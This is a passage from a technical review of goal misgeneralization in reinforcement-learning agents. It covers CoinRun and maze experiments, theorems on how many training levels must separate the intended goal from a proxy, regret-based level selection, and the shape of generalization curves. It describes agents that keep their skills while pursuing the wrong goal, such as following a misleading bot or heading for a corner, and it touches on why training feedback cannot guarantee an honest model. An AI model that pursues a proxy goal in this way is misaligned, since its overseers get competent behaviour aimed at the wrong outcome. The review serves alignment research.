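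| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four cases as intended, but the researchers wrote these paths themselves to imitate each kind of behaviour. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games. For CoinRun, the diagnosis is based on the agent's observed behaviour and tests such as the passable wall.

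Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that includes systems trained without reinforcement learning. It also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the test setting, meaning that a little extra training would get it to perform the task well. If the CoinRun agent could not have reached the moved coin even with that training, they would call this a failure of capability instead. They describe their account of capability as provisional.

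### Does the agent have a goal at all?

A sceptic could argue that an agent that always runs right has a habit, not a goal. CoinRun gives this view some support, because the blind policy collected almost as many coins and the trained agent ran straight through the wall that was thought to be its goal. Shah and colleagues' definition applies in either case, because it requires only that the behaviour be consistent with performing some other task well, not that the network represent a goal internally.

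*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a stricter test by checking whether an agent would change its behaviour if the outcome were already guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent would not, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin, though it may have had another goal. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour, so it passed.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a network that Langosco's team had trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. They used about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network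 therefore appears to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through it tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%. Editing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards a part of the maze that the researchers had chosen. A simple habit of moving up and right would not explain this. The researchers could only partly control the agent, though, and some parts of the maze were much harder to steer it to than others.

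*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the sceptical view further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internal states. One difficulty is that any policy maximizes some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids that trivial result by allowing only goals that depend on states and not on the agent's actions.

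To judge how an agent will behave on new levels, it may be enough to attribute a goal to it that gives accurate predictions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this with 108 agents trained to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, in a new maze every episode. They then placed two objects in each test maze, using 276 different pairings, and recorded which one each agent reached first. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairings to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairings, although the training reward did not require the agents to be this consistent.

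### A correct reward can still teach the wrong goal

Specification gaming occurs when an agent exploits a badly written reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes specification gaming from misgeneralization, and uses the coin experiment to illustrate misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that pursued the wrong goal in an experiment that wasn't designed to show this. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed every episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it was sometimes accompanied by a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always chose a wrong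 order, the agent followed it too and kept receiving penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards. It scored far worse than a random policy. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which they count as a failure of capability.

In another of their examples, Monster Gridworld, the training levels contained some evidence about the right goal. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield, so shields are useful only while monsters remain. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost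 the same as the one trained on 200-step episodes.

### Why more levels of the same kind cannot settle the goal

In CoinRun, the training levels carry no such evidence, and adding more of them does not help. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let C be the set of all levels that the generator can make, and J(π, c) the expected return of policy π on level c. Let π_coin be a policy that heads for the coin, and π_right an equally skilful one that heads for the right end.
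2. On every level in C, the coin is at the right end. The two policies therefore earn the same, J(π_coin, c) = J(π_right, c).
3. Their average returns are then equal on any N levels from C, whether N is 100 or 100 million. PPO optimizes only this return, so nothing in its objective favours π_coin.
4. Their returns are also equal on held-out levels from C. Both policies can have a generalization gap of zero, so the standard test cannot tell them apart.
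5. Whatever makes training arrive at one policy and not the other must come from outside the levels. It comes from the learner's inductive bias, meaning the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and from chance.

A simple model makes the last step concrete. Suppose training starts with a weight on each policy and multiplies it, for every level, by a factor that measures how well the policy did there. After N levels,

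w_coin / w_right = (initial ratio) × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_N,

where each L is the ratio of the two factors for one level. When the policies do equally well on every level, each L is 1 and the initial ratio never changes. PPO does not literally work this way, but it has no more information to go on.

Training on more levels weakens the background cues that Song and colleagues studied, because those cues point to different actions on different levels. But the right end of a CoinRun level leads to the reward on every level, so more levels only reinforce that cue.

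Langosco and colleagues compare this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Two reward functions can both explain all of an agent's observed behaviour but call for different behaviour in unobserved situations. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a related result for AI systems that answer questions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). An honest system reports its own beliefs, while another might report whatever its human evaluators would judge to be true. Even if the evaluators make no mistakes in training, no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

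The missing information can come from sources other than more training levels. Armstrong and colleagues showed their agent 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward. Their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for reaching the coin, and a person could choose between them by comparing two images. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, up from 59.1%. Armstrong and some of his co-authors work for the company that owns the algorithm, and the paper does not describe in detail how the algorithm works.

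### Which goal the agent ends up with

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal because the proxies use simpler features or offer more frequent signs of progress. In Keys and Chests, an agent comes across a key before it can open any chest. In CoinRun, even a coin-seeking agent has to run right until the coin comes into view.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an informal online discussion of these experiments, suggests why training might favor simple goals. A goal that takes fewer parameters to encode leaves the others free to vary, so more of the possible networks pursue it, and training is more likely to produce one of them. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The discussion includes no experiment testing either idea.

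The colour preference in the yellow-line maze shows that incidental factors can decide which goal an agent pursues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of that game. They redrew the line and the gem because the original game shrinks its images so much that lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Most agents still chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead, many chose the line, while others that differed only in their random seed chose the gem.

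The proposed explanation is that a network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and the choice is arbitrary. An agent that relies on the green channel will favour a yellow gem over a red line, because the red line has no green. This explains much, but not all, of the variation between agents. In a further test, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, and only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

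Brown and Young found the opposite preference. Their agents usually favoured objects that shared their goal's shape over objects that shared its colour. They model this by giving each feature a salience s, which governs how quickly training raises its value. If the features do not affect one another and all start at zero, their formula implies that an object that shares only the shape of the training goal has

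s_shape² / (s_shape² + s_colour²)

of the goal's value. If shape is twice as salient as colour, that is 80%, and an object that shares only the colour has 20%. These agents saw a new maze in every episode, so even an unlimited supply of layouts left it to salience whether shape or colour counted.

An agent's earlier training also matters. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another, the agents still partly valued features of the first. A version of their model that ignored the order of the two stages predicted the results almost as well, so order has a fairly small effect. Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once, so the preference for shape may not hold elsewhere.

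### Is this just shortcut learning?

Image classifiers often learn an easy feature that happens to go with the right answer. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of wolves in snow may label any animal in snow a wolf. On one view, an agent that runs to the end of the level has learned the same kind of shortcut, and the term "goal misgeneralization" adds nothing. Shah and colleagues accept much of this view. They treat goal misgeneralization as one kind of robustness failure and give the wolf classifier as an example of it.

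They keep a separate term because the agent remains competent. A classifier that fails gives a wrong label, but the agent that follows a misleading bot still steers around obstacles to reach the wrong spheres. Langosco and colleagues add that capabilities and goals are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, because capabilities depend on understanding how the environment works and goals depend on understanding what it rewards.

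The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of its world and of the reward. Better predictions of the world would normally help it in unfamiliar situations, but if the reward model is systematically biased, they make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. A measure that improves skill can therefore do harm, even though the cause may be the same as in ordinary shortcut learning.

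### Variety in the layout and variety in the goal

Training on more levels can also improve an agent's skills while making goal misgeneralization possible. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must be correlated with the intended goal in training but not in the test. An agent that has memorized a few levels doesn't meet the first condition and tends to die or get stuck on a new level. An agent trained on 100,000 levels crosses the new level safely but leaves the coin behind.

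In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin loses no more reward than one that falls into a pit, since both miss the coin's 10 points. Pursuing the wrong goal lowered reward more in the sphere game, where each wrong visit carried a penalty and a competent agent could make many such visits. Evidence that competent failures are worse than incompetent ones therefore depends on what the environment penalizes.

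CoinRun's 100,000 training levels varied in their platforms, enemies and artwork, which taught the agent to move through a level, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went past it far less often. These are distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy loses reward under the intended goal.

It is hard to know in advance which features need to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book a user's meetings with friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it keeps pushing restaurants when she asks for a video call. Nobody had thought to include a pandemic in the training data. Even when a generator does produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, they may be too rare to help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax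 Regret* (2025) points out that in that case a policy with the wrong goal is close to optimal on average, so ordinary training creates little pressure to correct it.

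## How many training levels must separate the intended goal from a proxy?

In the small games tested so far, it was enough for between 1% and 10% of training levels to separate the intended goal from the proxy when training drew levels at random. Training methods that select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score need far fewer, in the best case about one level in 100,000.

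### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed randomly instead of at the end of the level. They tested each agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it missed the coin and ran to the end. To separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill, they also counted how often it died or got stuck on levels like those in its training. Agents ran past the coin much less often when 2% of their training levels had random coins, and higher shares reduced the failure further. In the team's usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels. They did not test any share between 0 and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

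In the maze experiment, the cheese appeared at random within a region at the top right, and the region's size varied from 1 (the corner itself) to 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

This is a different kind of variety from the random coins. In a region five squares wide, the cheese is usually not in the corner itself, so a policy that walks to the exact corner and stops would miss it in most mazes. But a policy that heads for the top right and looks for cheese only when it gets there would lose very little reward. This may be why the network Mini and colleagues studied, trained with a five-by-five region, was still drawn to the corner.

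### How a policy can fail every distinguishing level and still be near-optimal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied the share of distinguishing levels directly, first in theory and then in experiments. As before, J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π on level c under the intended goal, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a given proxy goal, they define two kinds of level:

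- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is distinguishing by a margin Δ if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than Δ short of the best achievable J(π, c).

The word "some" makes the second definition broad. Suppose walls cut the agent off from the corner of a maze but not from the cheese. No policy can then reach the corner, so all policies do equally well on the proxy goal of reaching it, including those that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though an agent with the proxy goal might happen to collect the cheese.

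Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and β the share of such levels once the agent is in use. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Training does not usually find the best possible policy. Let ε be the training shortfall, the amount by which the policy's average return on the training levels may fall below the best achievable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some policy meets this standard in training and yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly afterwards, losing more than βΔ of the return it could have had. The proof constructs that policy:

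1. On every level, let the policy do what is optimal for the proxy goal. On each distinguishing level, choose a version of this behaviour that loses more than Δ, which exists by definition.
2. On non-distinguishing levels, the policy loses nothing, because what is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal.
3. On distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1, since returns lie between 0 and 1. These levels make up a share α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε.
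4. After training, it loses more than Δ on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βΔ.

If ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01, a policy that fails every distinguishing level loses at most 0.01 on average in training, half of the permitted shortfall. If every level after training is distinguishing and each failure lowers the return by 0.95, the policy's average return is 0.95 below the best possible.

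This argument does not depend on the number of training levels N. A policy that fails 1,000 distinguishing levels out of 100,000 has the same average loss as one that fails 100,000 out of 10 million. Generating more levels in the same proportions therefore does not strengthen the incentive to learn the intended goal, though it may give the policy more time to learn it.

If α is only slightly above ε, a near-optimal policy can still fail most of the distinguishing levels. With ε = 0.02, α = 0.03 and a full point lost for each failure, it can fail up to two thirds of them (0.03 × 2/3 = 0.02). With α = 0.1, it can still fail one in five. The permitted failure rate on distinguishing levels is ε/α, so it falls only gradually as their share rises.

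The theorem shows that such a policy exists. Whether training would find it depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem does not model, so finding the threshold for a real agent requires experiments.

### Thresholds in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of three of Langosco's games, each on a 13-by-13 grid where about a quarter of the squares are walls. The agent, a mouse, sees the whole grid as a stack of yes-or-no layers, one for the walls, one for its own position and others for the objects. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish.

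For each game, the researchers wrote two level generators, one for non-distinguishing and one for mostly distinguishing levels, and mixed them in a proportion set by α. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained the agents with PPO for 200 million timesteps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. The standard method, domain randomization, draws a fresh batch of levels from the mixture for each round of training. The last column gives the approximate α at which agents trained this way learned the intended goal.

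| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

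Below these shares, agents still played the non-distinguishing levels well, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish. They had kept their skill and were pursuing the proxy. The evidence is less direct in Keys and Chests, where the proxy is hard to write as a reward. The researchers instead tracked how many keys the agent was carrying, reasoning that a mouse with more than three keys has collected more than it can use.

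These agents saw far more distinguishing levels than the CoinRun agents did. Each round of training covers 32,768 timesteps across 256 parallel games. If each game gets one new level per round, 200 million timesteps use about 1.6 million levels, of which about 16,000 are distinguishing when α is 1%. That was not enough to stop agents from heading for the corner in Cheese in the Corner, whereas 2,000 levels with moved coins made a large difference in CoinRun.

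### Why the figures differ

The percentages differ partly because the experiments measured different things. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when 2% of levels were randomized, and more randomization improved the agents further. The maze figures are rough thresholds above which agents trained on random levels did well. The experiments also used different networks, images and mazes, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

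The reward lost by pursuing the proxy does not explain why CoinRun needed so few distinguishing levels. Armstrong and colleagues' blind policy still hit the coin in more than half of the levels, so ignoring the coin loses only about half of the available reward on a distinguishing level. By the reasoning behind the first theorem, misgeneralization is easier to overlook when it loses less reward, so CoinRun should have needed a larger share of distinguishing levels than a game where the wrong choice loses nearly all the reward.

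How easily the network picks up the proxy probably matters more. The researchers tested this in Cheese on a Dish, where the cheese and the dish would be interchangeable if the agent observed them in the same way. In the main experiments, they marked the dish's position in six identical layers and the cheese's in only one, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they used one layer for each, agents trained on random levels were fairly robust even at small α. Adding dish layers made the same training much more likely to produce agents that sought the dish. The game's rules and reward stayed the same, so the change in the agent's observations moved the threshold.

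Brown and Young found a related effect in agents trained on one object and then another. When the second object shared a feature with the first, such as its colour, the agents came to value the shared feature more and the new feature much less than they would have otherwise. Something similar may happen in Cheese in the Corner. When going to the corner earns the reward in nearly every level, little reward is left for the network to associate with the cheese. But Brown and Young did not vary the share of distinguishing levels, so their experiments support this explanation only by analogy.

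Training length also matters, since longer training should reduce ε. The researchers extended the random-sampling runs in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion timesteps, with three runs per setting. At an α of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped going for the dish. At lower values of α, further training helped less and less.

If we again estimate one new level per game in each round, the agents at 0.1% had seen about 12,000 distinguishing levels by the end, close to the 16,000 that sufficed at 1% in the shorter runs. At 0.01%, the long runs would have included only about 1,200. These figures fit the hypothesis that an agent in this game needs to see some 10,000 distinguishing levels, regardless of how many ordinary levels are mixed in. They do not establish it, and Cheese in the Corner evidently needs more. A direct test would fix the number of distinguishing levels and vary the number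 of ordinary ones.

An agent can pursue the proxy early in training even when a large share of levels distinguish it from the intended goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a similar game, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent learned to head for the top-left corner before it learned to go straight to the cheese, so a test partway through training could have found a misgeneralizing agent.

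### Choosing levels by regret

Random sampling spends nearly all of its practice on ordinary levels when α is small. A training method could instead look for the levels where the current policy does badly and use those more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with regret, which for a policy π on level c is

G(π, c) = max J(π′, c) − J(π, c),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. If an agent always runs to the corner, a maze with the cheese there has almost no regret, and a maze with the cheese elsewhere has a regret close to 1. An algorithm that looks for high regret will therefore find the second kind of maze without anyone having told it what the proxy goal is.

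Low return is a poor substitute for high regret when selecting training levels, because unsolvable mazes also have low return. About 18% of the randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner have no open route to it, so every policy scores zero there and has zero regret. When the researchers selected levels for low return, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the stored levels in most settings. The agents received so little reward that they performed badly even on ordinary mazes.

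The simpler of the two regret-based methods is a robust form of prioritized level replay, the method of repeating useful levels described earlier. It keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates at random between two kinds of round:

1. In a search round, it draws new levels from the training mixture, lets the agent play them, and estimates the regret on each. The agent does not learn from these rounds. The levels with the highest regret enter the store and push out those with the lowest.
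2. In a training round, it draws levels from the store, mostly those with the highest regret, and the agent learns from them with PPO. The algorithm then updates their regret estimates, so a level becomes less likely to return once the agent plays it well.

On average, there were two search rounds for each training round. The robust version can only repeat levels it has already drawn from the mixture, so a small α limits what it can find.

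ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds a third kind of round. After each training round, it makes 12 small random changes to the levels the agent has just practised, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. The agent plays the edited levels without learning from them, and those with high regret enter the store. One maze with misplaced cheese can thus lead to many similar mazes. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels only from those it had already found.

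Both methods need an estimate of regret, which is difficult because it depends on the best achievable return. The researchers compared two ways of obtaining that return. The "oracle" computes it exactly, which in the cheese games means finding the shortest route. The "max-latest" estimate uses the highest return that any attempt at the level has earned so far, then subtracts the current policy's average return. It requires no special knowledge of the game, but if the agent has never reached the cheese on a level, the highest return so far is zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, however bad the policy is.

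### What minimax regret guarantees

These methods are approximations of an objective called minimax regret. It asks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an opponent chooses the worst possible distribution over levels for that policy:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ),

where G(π, Λ) is the average regret when levels come from the distribution Λ.

In their second theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns a return within ε of the best on any distribution of levels the opponent could have chosen. The agent sees the whole level, so it can in principle play each one optimally, which makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every such distribution, including the one it meets after training.

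This guarantee does not depend on α. In the earlier example, the policy that ignored the cheese was near-optimal in training because only 1% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. Here the opponent would choose only those levels, so the policy's regret would be close to 1, far above the 0.02 allowed.

The researchers also prove the converse. If a policy is within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels, it must be within ε of the minimax regret optimum. Anyone who wants robustness to every possible shift therefore needs a policy near that optimum, whatever method they use.

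The guarantee weakens when the opponent is imperfect. If the search finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound on the shortfall rises from ε to ε + η. In practice, η matters most, because the search may miss the rare levels on which the agent fails.

The bound also weakens when the agent cannot see everything that matters. If two levels look identical but need opposite first moves, and a wrong move loses the whole reward, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5. A policy that goes to the displaced cheese only half the time would also have a regret of 0.5 on mazes with displaced cheese, so it could count as minimax-optimal even though it could easily do better on them. The three maze games avoid this problem because the agent sees the whole grid. In a first-person game, where the agent does not, the bound includes an extra term for the unavoidable regret.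 The researchers note that a refined objective, which goes on to reduce regret on the remaining levels, could address the problem.

### Where the search worked and where it failed

Both regret-based methods usually trained on distinguishing levels much more often than those levels appeared in the underlying mixture. In each game, they taught the intended goal at values of α where random sampling taught the proxy. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of these methods succeeded at an α of 1%, about a tenth of what random sampling needed, and some succeeded at lower values. ACCEL with the exact regret calculation was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. At that value, a run in one of the cheese games draws only about 16 distinguishing levels from the mixture, so nearly all the useful practice must have come from repeating and editing them.

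Robust replay with the max-latest estimate was the weakest of the regret-based combinations overall, and each method did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. The researchers also tested individual agents from Cheese in the Corner on one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. The better methods collected the cheese in more positions, but some agents failed in certain positions.

Training runs with the regret-based methods took about twice as long as runs with random sampling, because the agent played many levels in the search rounds without learning from them. But extra training alone does not explain the gain. In Cheese on a Dish, random sampling at the lowest shares still did worse after 1.5 billion timesteps than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

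ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. Distinguishing levels in this game have only 3 chests and 10 keys, so an agent rarely does well on them by chance. The highest return so far therefore stays low, which puts the estimated regret far below the true regret, and the method passes over the levels that would have corrected the agent. Editing made this worse because it let the method fill the store with more levels that the faulty estimate ranked highly. ACCEL did well in the same game with exact regret, so the problem lay in the estimate.

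Computing the exact regret in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. Nobody can list every good strategy like this in a more realistic task. The researchers suggest training a second network to estimate the best achievable return, but they did not test this.

No one appears to have independently replicated these thresholds yet. Elliott and colleagues used a similar maze, but their study is about how policies change during training, and Farrugia-Roberts worked on both studies.

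### When the training levels contain no distinguishing ones

When α = 0, as in ordinary CoinRun, robust replay cannot help because it selects only from levels where pursuing the proxy also achieves the intended goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of ACCEL whose last edit to each level could move the cheese to a random square or, in Keys and Chests, randomly choose whether keys or chests were scarce. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, where the original mixture has no such levels, with both methods of estimating regret. In another version, the last edit made each level distinguishing or non-distinguishing in the same proportions as the original mixture. It did worse than the version in the main experiments because edited copies of distinguishing levels usually became non-distinguishing.

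The success at α = 0 depends on the designer's decision to let the cheese move. The designer doesn't have to know that the agent would otherwise learn to go to the corner, because the search can detect this from the regret. But the editing tools have to be able to vary whatever separates the two goals. For the meeting assistant imagined by Shah and colleagues, the tools would need to be able to generate a pandemic, or another reason why a restaurant is a bad place to meet.

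The researchers explicitly assume that the agent can train on the distinguishing levels once these have been identified. They also assume that the reward on those levels is reliable and favours the intended goal. This holds trivially in a maze, because the cheese is worth a point wherever it is. But designers are most likely to get the reward wrong in rare situations. If the reward is wrong in some of them, the measured regret is wrong too, and a method that concentrates on high regret could give the agent extra training on the wrong reward.

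## Is the change from memorizing to generalizing gradual or sudden?

The average score on unseen levels rises gradually as researchers add training levels, and none of the large sweeps shows a jump. But during the training of a single agent, behaviour can stay almost constant for a long time and then change quickly, as Elliott and colleagues observed in a small grid world. Increasing the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy also seems to have a gradual effect, though there are few measurements and a tipping point is possible.

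### The gain from each doubling

Training sets in these sweeps grow by factors rather than fixed steps, so the gain from each doubling is a natural measure of progress. Each entry in the table is the gain from one doubling, in percentage points, calculated from the scores on unseen levels that Cobbe and colleagues published for CoinRun and RandomMazes.

| Doubling of the training set | CoinRun, Nature-CNN | CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | RandomMazes |
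|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.6 | – |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | – | – | 5.6 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | – | – | 4.6 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | – | – | 1.4 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | – | – | 0.1 |

The improvement is spread over several doublings of the number of training levels. With IMPALA-CNN, the score on unseen CoinRun levels rises by 18 points between 500 levels and an unlimited supply, and the largest gain from a single doubling is a third of that. In RandomMazes, the score rises by 31 points in total from 1,000 mazes, and each doubling contributes less than a fifth of the rise. The maze scores increase by a nearly constant 5 points per doubling up to 64,000 mazes, then stop rising because there is almost nothing left to gain.

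The number of training levels at which generalization improves fastest varies. IMPALA-CNN gains most between 1,000 and 2,000 levels, Nature-CNN gains most between 4,000 and 8,000 in the same game, and gains in the mazes have no clear peak. Agents therefore do not all stop memorizing at the same number of levels.

The apparent shape also depends on how one plots the results. Against the raw number of levels, the IMPALA-CNN curve rises quickly and then flattens, because 500 extra levels add 4.6 points at the low end and 8,000 extra levels add only 0.5 at the high end. If one counts failures instead of successes, the steepest part is between 2,000 and 4,000 training levels, where the failure rate on unseen levels fell from 9.1% to 4.1%, the largest proportional drop for any doubling.

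CoinRun-Platforms, the harder game with many coins, has a coarser grid of training set sizes, each four times the last. From each size to the next, the score rises by 1.8, 1.6, 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 points per doubling. The dip to 0.4 may be noise, since each point averages only three runs, but the score keeps rising as the training set grows 4,000-fold.

### How large a jump could the grid hide?

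Doubling the number of levels at each step leaves gaps too wide to show exactly where a change happens, but it does limit how large a hidden jump could be. If the score never falls as levels are added, a jump between two neighbouring points cannot exceed the difference between their scores, which is at most about 6 points in the table. The exception is between 100 and 500 CoinRun levels, where IMPALA-CNN gained 13.7 points and Cobbe and colleagues measured nothing in between.

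The small spread between runs suggests that the averages are not hiding sudden jumps that occur at a different number of levels in each run. If half the runs at some training-set size had jumped by 30 points and half had not, their standard deviation would be about 15 points. The measured standard deviation for IMPALA-CNN never exceeded 2.3 points in CoinRun or 1.9 in RandomMazes.

Average scores can still hide sudden changes in some part of the game, so a smooth curve may consist of many small steps. For example, an agent might learn all at once to handle one kind of obstacle, but its average score over 10,000 episodes would rise only slightly.

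All the CoinRun agents in the sweep trained for the same length of time, and longer training might shift their curve or make it steeper. The CoinRun agents that Hilton and colleagues trained to study interpretable features gained about 10 points per doubling between 1,000 and 3,000 levels, compared with 6.1 for the steepest doubling above. These agents had a different network and may also have trained for longer, and either difference could have contributed to the steeper rise.

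### The share of distinguishing levels

The thresholds of 1% and 10% in the three maze games don't establish that the change is sudden. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* plots scores averaged over several agents against α, the share of distinguishing levels, on a logarithmic axis that covers four powers of ten. An average halfway between failure and success could come from agents that each succeed half the time, or from a mix of agents that always succeed and agents that always fail.

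Maps of individual agents help to separate these cases. Tests moved the cheese around a single Cheese in the Corner maze, and agents collected it from a larger part of the maze as α rose. An agent that switched abruptly from one goal to the other would have gone from collecting the cheese at almost no positions to collecting it at almost all of them. These agents were in between, which suggests a gradual change, although the maps show only the first of eight runs for each setting.

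The CoinRun results fit a gradual change, because shares above 2% reduced the failure further. But nobody tested shares between 0 and 2%, so a sharp change could have happened there.

The theory of approximately optimal policies also predicts a continuous change. With a training shortfall ε of 0.02, the permitted failure rate on distinguishing levels, ε/α, is 100% at α = 0.02, 50% at 0.04 and 25% at 0.08. The slope of this limit changes abruptly at α = ε, but the limit itself does not jump. A real agent could still switch abruptly while staying within the limit.

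### Plateaus in a world with cheese in the corner

The clearest jumps appear over the course of training. Elliott and colleagues simplified Cheese in the Corner by removing the inner walls, which leaves an open square of 11 by 11 cells. The cheese is placed uniformly at random with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. The mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, discounted by γ for each step it takes. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

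They trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The agents typically moved through a sequence of distinct policies:

- In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is and wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2b, it heads for the top-left corner by a shortest path, and takes a route through the cheese if the cheese lies on the way.
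- In phase 3, it goes straight to the cheese.

The researchers also define a phase 2a, in which the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese entirely. In the training run they describe in most detail, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the agent spent long periods in phases 1 and 2b, and its regret fell quickly between them. (The caption to that run puts the cheese in the corner in about a third of episodes, but α = 0.6 implies about 40%.)

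A phase 2b agent is already optimal on ordinary levels, where the cheese is in the corner. But when the mouse and cheese are placed at random, it reaches the cheese in only about 29% of levels, because it never moves down or right. Elliott and colleagues point out that if they had stopped this run after 2,000 updates, the agent would still have sought the corner.

The number of levels cannot explain these jumps. Each update used 9,600 episodes, about 5,760 of them drawn from all 14,520 placements, so the agent had very probably met every possible level within some 30 updates. It left phase 1 much later. A formula that the researchers fitted to their runs gives the number of updates before the move from phase 1 to phase 2b as

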